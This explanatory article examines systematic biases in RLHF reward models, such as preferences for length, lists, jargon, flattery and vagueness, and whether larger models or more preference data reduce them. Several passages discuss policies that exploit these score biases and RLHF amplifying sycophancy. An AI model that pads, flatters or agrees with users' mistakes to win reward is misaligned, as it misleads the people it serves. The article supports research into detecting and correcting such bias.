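# Systematic bias in reward models, and whether scale removes it

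## What a reward model is and how it comes to be biased

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on choices that people, or other language models, have made between answers, then use its scores to train chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers use it because most people can pick the better of two poems or two tactful refusals, even though nobody can write a formula for what makes one good.

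The score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with or flatter the user over correct ones). Larger models with more training data get better at most tasks, but whether scale can also reduce these biases depends on where they originate.

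### From preference pairs to scores

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt and two answers, usually from the model under development or a closely related one. A labeller reads both answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the mark make a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual rating scales, which are a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Training commonly discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer was preferred. The "chosen" answer is therefore the one the labeller judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

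Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around half a million dollars, so many teams turn to labels from AI models or to choices that people have already made for other reasons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, by pairing two replies to the same question when their net votes differed. Whatever its source, a label records which answer won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out. A labeller who picks an answer because it is correct produces the same label as one who picks it because it looks thorough.

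The reward model starts as a base model, an existing language model not yet trained on preference pairs. Its last layer normally gives a probability for every possible next word fragment. Developers replace that layer with a small linear one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The other layers start with the base model's weights.

To train it they need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

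$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score difference of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.73, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.62, and equal scores give 0.50. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice. If the chosen answer was assigned 0.73, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, typically in a single pass through the pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

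Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5, so it should be preferred 38% of the time, but the reward model adds 1.0 to A's score because A is longer. The difference changes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. The bonus can reverse the order of answers that are similar in quality, but not of answers that are far apart.

### How the scores shape a policy

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. The simplest way to apply a reward model to it is best-of-N sampling: the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy's weights. Suppose half of the policy's answers are long, and the length bonus is so big that any long answer outscores any short one. Best-of-4 then returns a long answer 15 times out of 16.

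Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces text that scores well and reads badly; Lambert mentions repetition and sudden switches of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to an answer, taken over answers $y$ that the new policy writes to a prompt $x$:

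$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\bigl(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting one. The divergence is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. If the starting policy splits evenly between two answers and the new one splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

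Training then maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example, the longer and worse answer scores 0.5 higher than the better one. With $\beta = 1$, its odds against the better answer grow by a factor of about 1.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a modest error in the score can still make the policy strongly favour worse answers.

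Under a KL penalty, the size of a score difference matters, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can therefore still lead to different policies under a KL penalty, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only rank answers correctly. That seems right for picking a winner from a list, but it is too weak a requirement under a KL penalty.

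A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. If the ideal policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The last term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. DPO puts the remaining log-ratio, known as the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. Bias in the labels enters the implicit reward just as it enters an explicit one.

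### What counts as a bias

A reward-model bias is a systematic difference in score caused by a feature that does not make the answer better for the purpose at hand. Lamparth and colleagues formalize this by calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed.

Whether length is relevant depends on "the purpose at hand". A student who asks why the sky is blue may want three paragraphs, while a driver who asks for the next exit wants four words. Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, though not every user does. Length also tends to be a real sign of quality, because a fuller answer has more room to be useful. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their definition may therefore class length as relevant rather than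 spurious. So a positive correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias. Showing bias requires cases where the extra length adds nothing, and people can disagree about which cases those are.

Bias can also be measured against human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) treats bias as systematic miscalibration, and one of its measures is how far model and human preferences diverge on pairs that isolate a single feature. A reward model that favors long answers exactly as much as people do is perfectly calibrated on that measure. It may still be biased by the definition above, if people chose the long answers because length looked like effort. Both standards are useful, but a result on one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

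### Labels, excess and inheritance

The difference between the yardsticks suggests a way to split a bias into components. Suppose labellers prefer one answer to another with probability $\sigma(\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell)$, where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality between the answers, $\Delta \ell$ is the difference in length, and $b$ is the undue weight they give to length. The trained reward model gives length a weight $\hat{b}$, which may differ from $b$.

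Label bias, $b$, is the part of the bias already present in the choices. Lambert lists several examples, including preferences for verbosity, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Written instructions to labellers would be unlikely to cover many of these.

Excess bias, $\hat{b} - b$, is a model's reliance on a feature beyond what the labels show. A plausible cause is that length is easier to detect than correctness, so a model trained on few pairs or with little capacity can lower its loss fastest by relying on length. Wang and colleagues found that their models' predictions tracked style more closely than the human labels did.

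Inherited bias comes from the base model and predates preference training. The new scalar layer computes its score from an internal state shaped by pretraining, including any values and associations learned from the pretraining text. These can differ between model families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. To isolate inherited bias cleanly, researchers can swap the base model while keeping the pairs and the training recipe fixed. Inherited and excess bias can overlap. If a bias came from the base model and training on the pairs neither taught nor corrected it, comparing the reward model with its labels will show it as excess bias.

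### What a perfect fit reproduces

Take one prompt and two answers, and let a fraction $p$ of labellers choose A. Write $d$ for the score difference $r_A - r_B$. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - p$. The slope is zero only where $\sigma(d) = p$, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the one minimum. The best possible score difference is the one that reproduces the labellers' choice probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same loss for diffusion models, describes the fit as minimising the KL divergence between the label frequencies and the predicted ones.

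If A and B are equally good but A's greater length leads 60% of labellers to choose it, the difference in reward that minimises the loss is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 in favour of A. The loss would be the same if those ten extra points came from A being better. Collecting more labels from the same people only makes the estimate of 60% more precise, and adding parameters only makes it easier for the model to fit.

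The same holds across all answers at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a reward model with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores it can assign. If the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the best-fitting scores reproduce every choice probability, including any lean in those choices. In the notation above, $\hat{b}$ converges to $b$, so scale can at best remove the part of the reward model's bias that exceeds the bias in the labels.

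That conclusion rests on assumptions, and each can fail in practice. The pairs must be unlimited and must cover the kinds of answer that the reward model will later score. The model must be able to represent any pattern of scores, and training must find the minimum. The labellers' choices must also have the Bradley-Terry form, which requires that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A beats C 88% of the time. If labellers pick A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three percentages.

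Without the last assumption, a reward model can still inherit bias from its labels. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the labels lean towards agreeing with the user, an imperfectly fitted model will too, as long as the lean is large relative to the fitting error. For instance, if all the relevant probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is one percentage point, an average lean of more than 0.11 in log-odds guarantees that agreeing answers score higher on average.

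Their result also affects how to measure the bias, because the relevant quantity is the average log-odds of winning, not the number of wins. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correct one. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is very bad, wins 1% of the time. Labellers then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the average score of the agreeing answers is slightly below that of the correct one. Win rates can therefore indicate a bias toward agreement when average scores do not.

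Disagreement among labellers causes a different failure. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when choices depend on something the reward model never receives as input, such as who the labeller is. With unlimited data, the fitted scores then rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Their hypothetical case is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the few who need it. The comparisons record how many people prefer each answer but not how much it matters to them, so a reward model that fits them perfectly teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Whether this is called label bias or majority rule, a larger reward model trained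 on the same comparisons would have the same problem.

### Parameters and pairs

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in the reward model or the number of preference pairs in its training set, and the two may affect a bias differently.

More pairs reduce sampling error, because random deviations from the true choice probability average out, but they don't remove a consistent shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, which makes them 15 points likelier to choose a certain style of answer. The overall probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score difference moves by 0.12. They have no measurement of such an effect in real preference data, but the arithmetic applies to any consistent shift. With 100 labels on such a comparison, the standard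 error is about five points, too large to detect the shift reliably. With 10,000 it is half a point, and the shift is clear. Extra pairs can therefore shrink excess bias while making the reward model learn a small label bias more reliably. A KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would turn that 0.12 score difference into odds of the favoured style about 3.3 times as high.

The kind of pair matters as well as the number. If every chosen answer in the training set is both better and longer, a model that scores quality and a model that scores length fit the data equally well, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not change that. Lamparth and colleagues note that comparisons leave the reward underdetermined in this way whatever the sample size. Which feature the model learns then depends on which one the base model makes easiest to use, unless new pairs are added in which the shorter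 answer is better.

A reward model with more parameters may recognise factual errors that a smaller one misses, and so rely less on length as a stand-in for quality. It can also fit subtler patterns in the labels, including unwanted ones. Larger reward models nearly always start from a different base model than smaller ones, so a comparison across sizes may reflect differences in inherited bias as well as capacity. Using base models from one family, as Wang and colleagues did with Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

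## Measuring bias with rewritten answers: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

The simplest test for bias is to score a set of ordinary answers and check whether the score rises with a feature such as word count. This test can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, because longer answers may also be better. Another test is to change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same as far as possible, and compare the scores of the two versions. Researchers have applied both tests to length and found rather different results.

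### Scores and length in natural answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In StackExchange, the labels came from votes. In RLCD, a language model was told to write one helpful and one unhelpful reply, and these instructions served as the labels. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length among them. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

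The labels favoured longer answers much less. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in StackExchange and 63.1% in RLCD. The gap does not establish excess bias, because an agreement rate and a correlation are on different scales, and quality alone could produce the correlation.

In a hypothetical test, four answers to one prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and true quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. An experimenter scores them with three different reward models, then pads the 100-word answer to 400 words without improving it.

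| Reward model | Scores of the four answers | Correlation with length | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One point per 100 words | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

On the natural answers the three models are identical, and only the padding separates them. In general, if the score is $r = a\,q + b\,\ell$, with $q$ for quality and $\ell$ for length, a line fitted to score against length has the slope

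$$\text{slope} = b + a\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

and only $b$ is the reward model's own response to length. The second term can also hide a bias. If the longer answers were the worse ones, with quality 4, 3, 2 and 1, the averaging model would give all four a score of 2.5, and the data would contain no trace of the 1.5 points it pays for padding. Regression can adjust for the second term, but only for features that somebody has thought to measure.

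Singhal and colleagues had better evidence than the correlation. They tracked the score difference on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most differences stayed near zero. When a model confidently preferred the rejected answer, that answer was nearly always the longer one. Quality, at least as the labels recorded it, can't explain those errors, because the labels favored the other answer.

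They also trained a policy on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, in place of the learned reward. Against the starting policy, this length-trained policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on StackExchange and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models graded the comparisons and may favor longer answers, but they were not judging on length alone. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave longer answers than the length-trained policy did, yet won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. A respectable win rate is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned much beyond length.

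Balancing the training labels by length had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the longer answer won half the time, whatever the difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and StackExchange but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets. On WebGPT it dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Part of that loss may come from having fewer pairs.

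### Rewriting an answer twice

The padding test in the table requires lengthening an answer without changing anything else. A language model can attempt this, but it tends to correct other flaws in the text too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They inserted typos into reviews that began with a vowel, left the others clean, and asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. A reward model should penalise the typos and ignore the first letter.

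Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a misspelled review so that it began with a consonant instead of a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, without being asked, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of zero.

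The same logic applies to length. Suppose a short answer scores $s$, extra length adds $b$, and the rewriter's tidying adds $e$. The lengthened version scores $s + b + e$, and the version shortened back again scores $s + e$. Subtracting the original's score from the lengthened version's gives $b + e$, while subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's gives $b$. In one example from their data, a scrappy list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, the longer rewrite scored 0.174, and the shortened rewrite of that scored 0.163. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the apparent gain from length from 0.040 to 0.010, because most of it came from the tidying.

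The average of such differences is an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's effect. The method can outperform the alternatives even when neither assumption holds exactly. As Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite and natural-answer estimates moved further from it.

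They then compared several high-ranking reward models of the time. For length, the natural-answer method gave much larger effects than the double rewrite, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the older method. That seems too strong as a general claim, given the confident errors that Singhal and colleagues found, but the gap between the two methods is a good reason to distrust a length correlation reported alone. The developers of one of the models had tried to remove length bias and other biases from an earlier model. The new model had improved less by the double-rewrite measure than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

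The first assumption is hard to meet for length, because a rewriter has to add or remove content to change it. In the solid-state drive example, the longer version added explanations to a bare list. If those explanations are useful, the subtraction doesn't separate their effect from that of length. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by using school mathematics questions, where a solution can run to nearly 500 words and still be verified as correct. Rewriting other features can fail because they don't apply to the text. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

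More recent papers try to measure the errors that rewriting introduces. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of a targeted edit with that of harmless edits, since a model may react to any change of wording. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two language models to grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change and preserved everything else. *VoirDire* (2026) studies a related method for models used as judges and derives a bound on the error that bad rewrites cause. The bound shrinks as the rewriting errors get smaller relative to the intended change.

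### Building the pairs for five features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya, Joshi and Yatskar apply the double rewrite to length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. Testing flattery requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 more, reasoning that a vague answer to a scientific question is plainly a flaw.

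GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it with more of the feature, then rewrote that version with less. The two rewrites formed the pair. For length, the instructions were to make the answer longer, then shorter, and "change *nothing* else". The vagueness instructions required much larger changes. The vague version had to touch on many aspects without detail, and the specific version had to go deeper into the most relevant one at roughly the same length. Those two texts contain different information, so a preference between them reflects content as well as tone. In the printed instructions for structure, the second step is to remove agreeable language, word for word as for flattery, with no mention of lists. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the supposedly plain answers may have kept some of their lists.

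Bharadwaj and colleagues then had people judge the same pairs. For four of the features, they recruited fluent English speakers in the US and UK through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Three people judged each pair, choosing the better answer or a tie and writing a short justification, and the majority decided the label. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. The human figures for vagueness are the least independent because these judges knew what they were testing for.

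The judges often disagreed. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it can't fall below 67%, and three judges choosing by coin toss would average 75%. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, but only 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. A clear majority across many pairs can still be informative even if the label on any single pair is unreliable.

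### Skew and miscalibration

Write $y_i^{+}$ for the version of answer $i$ with more of the feature and $y_i^{-}$ for the version with less. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the first above the second:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-})\bigr]$$

Human skew is the same calculation applied to the majority votes. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores one version higher and the human majority chose the other.

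A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on many pairs. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, people prefer the longer version in pairs 1 to 3 and a reward model prefers it in pairs 4 to 6. Both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on six pairs, a miscalibration of 60%. The skew gap is a lower bound on miscalibration because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat zero miscalibration as the ideal, but the labels are so noisy that a second panel of people wouldn't reach zero either.

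Neither measure uses the size of the score difference. A reward model that scores the longer version 0.01 higher in every pair has a skew of 100%. One that scores it 3 points higher in half the pairs and slightly lower in the other half has a skew of 50%, but could do much more harm under a KL penalty.

### What people and models preferred

The four reward models came from the Gemma and Llama families and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, collected by the developer Skywork. On average, they scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. With about 90 usable pairs, the margin of error is up to ten points either way, so the models' preference for length is modest, but the 26-point gap between them and people is large.

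Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena. Yet people seem to dislike an answer more when words are added to it. We would expect this if much of the correlation between length and preference in natural data comes from content.

For jargon, the reward models had a skew of 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. A reward model that ignored jargon would have a skew near 50%, because other small differences between the versions would decide each pair. So these models did not share people's dislike of jargon, but they did not favour it either. This counts as a bias only when human preferences are the standard. Miscalibration exceeded 50%, which is about what those two rates would produce if the models' choices were unrelated to people's.

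The bias toward vagueness looks worse. Reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, well above the human rate, and again disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. They preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so equally often, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 13% of pairs.

In the flattery pairs, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often. Three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. The cause of this difference is unclear, because the judges compared both answers together while a reward model scores each one separately, and the judges were also trained differently. These pairs test tone more than accuracy, since both versions can be correct. A model can therefore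 do well on them and still reward agreement with a user's mistake.

All these figures for reward models are averages over the four models, so they don't show whether the 27-billion-parameter model was less biased than the 2-billion-parameter one.

### Tracing the preferences to the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for each feature in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They also correlated the difference in each feature between two answers with which answer was preferred. For length on the rewritten pairs, the correlation was −0.09 for people and 0.67 for a strong reward model. Across the five features, the average was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for the model.

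They conclude that reward models magnify small imbalances in the training data. This is plausible for jargon, because technical words often accompany expertise in natural answers. Labels can therefore mildly favour jargon even if readers dislike it when nothing else differs. A reward model trained on those labels would be unlikely to learn to penalise it.

This explanation fits length less well. Length correlated about as weakly with the training labels as with the human choices on rewritten pairs, so there is no obvious bias in the labels to magnify. A strong preference for length would then be excess bias, perhaps inherited from the base model. The labels could also favor length without the correlation showing it, as in the four-answer example, if the longer answers in the Skywork data tended to be worse.

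### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy. They found pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the existing reward models on between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding 250 natural pairs for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

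| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. The models chose the shorter version more often, but not much more often on the pairs where people had chosen it. A flat penalty on length would have a similar effect.

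The training appears to have overcorrected for structure and flattery, though the intervals are too wide to be sure. Beforehand, the reward models matched people on structure and already favored flattery less than people did, and the training lowered their preference for both. The new pairs make overcorrection likely because they add the feature to an answer that had already lost. The label is therefore correct whether or not the feature matters, but the feature becomes correlated with losing, and a model can learn to penalize the feature from that as readily as it can learn to ignore it.

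GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites, often from the same instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-4o's way of being vague or technical. Testing on another model's rewrites would show how much.

Combining 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as treating each bias separately. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, jargon skew from 47.5% to just over 23%, and vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. For jargon and vagueness at least, the kind of pair mattered far more than the number, since the 1,500 new pairs had these effects even though the original training set had 80,000.

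## Length and formatting in reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

To test whether scale reduces a bias, researchers need reward models of different sizes, trained on the same pairs and, as far as possible, built on the same kind of base model. Wang and colleagues, working mainly in Alibaba's Qwen team, trained such a series and called it WorldPM. The larger models relied less on length and formatting, as did models trained on more pairs. This is the strongest published evidence that scale can reduce a reward-model bias.

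### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Wang and colleagues took their labels from net votes on StackExchange, adding one vote for a reply the asker had accepted. Pairs decided by wide margins gave no consistent advantage over pairs decided by one or two votes.

The training pairs came from StackExchange, which was chosen after a trial. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with 76.7% of the labels in RMB, a benchmark labelled mostly by GPT-4. Training on the same number of pairs from Quora gave 66.1%, and from Reddit 59.5%. In the full run, Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters each trained for one pass over about 15 million pairs. Because no pair was repeated, a model couldn't lower its training loss by memorising individual pairs.

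They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from other sources, using three groups of test sets. In the adversarial group, the rejected answer reads well but contains a planted factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. At every model size, loss on these sets fell roughly as a power law in the number of training pairs, so each doubling cut it by a similar proportion.

The objective group covers coding, mathematics, science and instruction following, where a program or a known solution determines which answer is correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six sets in this group. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72-billion model improved on all six.

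The subjective group records which answer someone preferred. Its labels come from Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators for the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. More training pairs did not lower the loss on these sets and sometimes raised it, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this failure to style.

### Correlating predictions with length

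Their measure of reliance on style is the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For each pair of answers A and B, record whether A is longer and whether the reward model scores A higher. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs where both are true, $n_{00}$ the number where neither is, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers where only one is. Then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

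where the terms under the root are the totals for each value of each variable. Take 100 pairs with $n_{11} = n_{00} = 35$ and $n_{10} = n_{01} = 15$. Every total is 50, so $\phi = (1225 - 225)/2500 = 0.4$. In plainer terms, the model picked the longer answer in 70 pairs out of 100. If people picked the longer answer in 60 of them, the coefficient for the labels would be 0.2.

On held-out StackExchange pairs, the models' predictions consistently correlated with length more strongly than the human labels did. The same was true of markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists, though markdown mattered less than length. Both correlations, measured by phi, tended to fall with more parameters and more training pairs. Accuracy rose at the same time, so the fall can't be explained by predictions becoming more random.

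Wang and colleagues conclude that the models over-rely on style early in training and then partly recover. But the comparison with the labels is less decisive than it looks, because phi counts only which answer won. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this preference perfectly gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning each such pair, so it always scores that answer higher. Its phi is 1 and the labels' phi is 0.2, even though the model is no more biased than the labels.

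As a reward model gets better at recognising quality, quality determines its choice in more pairs and phi falls, even if the bonus for length stays the same. The falling correlations therefore show that length decides fewer comparisons in larger models, but not that the bonus has shrunk, and a KL-penalised policy responds to the bonus. Wang and colleagues could have measured the bonus by comparing scores for rewritten versions of the same answer. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the adversarial and objective groups, includes versions of each answer in different styles, but they used only the originals.

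### When the shorter answer wins

On held-out pairs where the chosen answer was the longer one, accuracy reached about 82% very early and stayed there. Where the chosen answer was shorter, accuracy began at 57% and rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

Singhal and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer in 59.6% of pairs in their StackExchange sample. If people prefer it in 60 pairs out of 100, these accuracies mean that the early model picks the longer answer about 66 times, correctly in 82% of those 60 pairs and wrongly in 43% of the other 40. The model would pick longer answers only as often as people do if its accuracy on pairs where people prefer the shorter answer rose to 73%, because its errors in the two directions would then balance.

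The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why the shorter winners matter so much late in training. A pair's pull on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives the chosen answer. A model that has learned only length gives the longer answer a 60% chance. Each of the 60 pairs with a longer winner then pulls with strength 0.4, and each of the 40 with a shorter winner pulls with strength 0.6. Both groups total 24 and pull the weight on length in opposite directions, so changing that weight can no longer lower the loss. Any further reduction has to come from another feature that separates winners from losers, such as whether the code runs.

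Learning the easy cue first is known in machine learning as shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) defines it as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training data but don't match the intended task. More capacity doesn't always prevent it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that larger image classifiers did better on average but worse on the minority of cases where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the species, models large enough to fit every training image had an error of at least 42.4% on the worst group, compared with 26.6% for a much smaller model.

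Those large classifiers apparently memorised the exceptions and kept using the shortcut for everything else. Memorising an exception doesn't help during a single pass through 15 million pairs, because the model never sees it again. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement. If so, scale may help less when reward models are trained on a small dataset for many passes.

### Adjusting for style

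Wang and colleagues used a regression from Chatbot Arena to see how style affected the subjective results. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to rank chatbots without rewarding them for long or heavily formatted answers. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the rankings: length in tokens (word fragments) and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. GPT-4o-mini then fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

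Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens is then worth 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. For reward models, Wang and colleagues replace the chatbots' ratings with the difference in score $D$, so that the adjusted difference is

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

where $Z$ holds the four style differences. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make $R$ predict the test labels as well as possible, then compare the loss with the loss when $\beta$ is fixed at zero.

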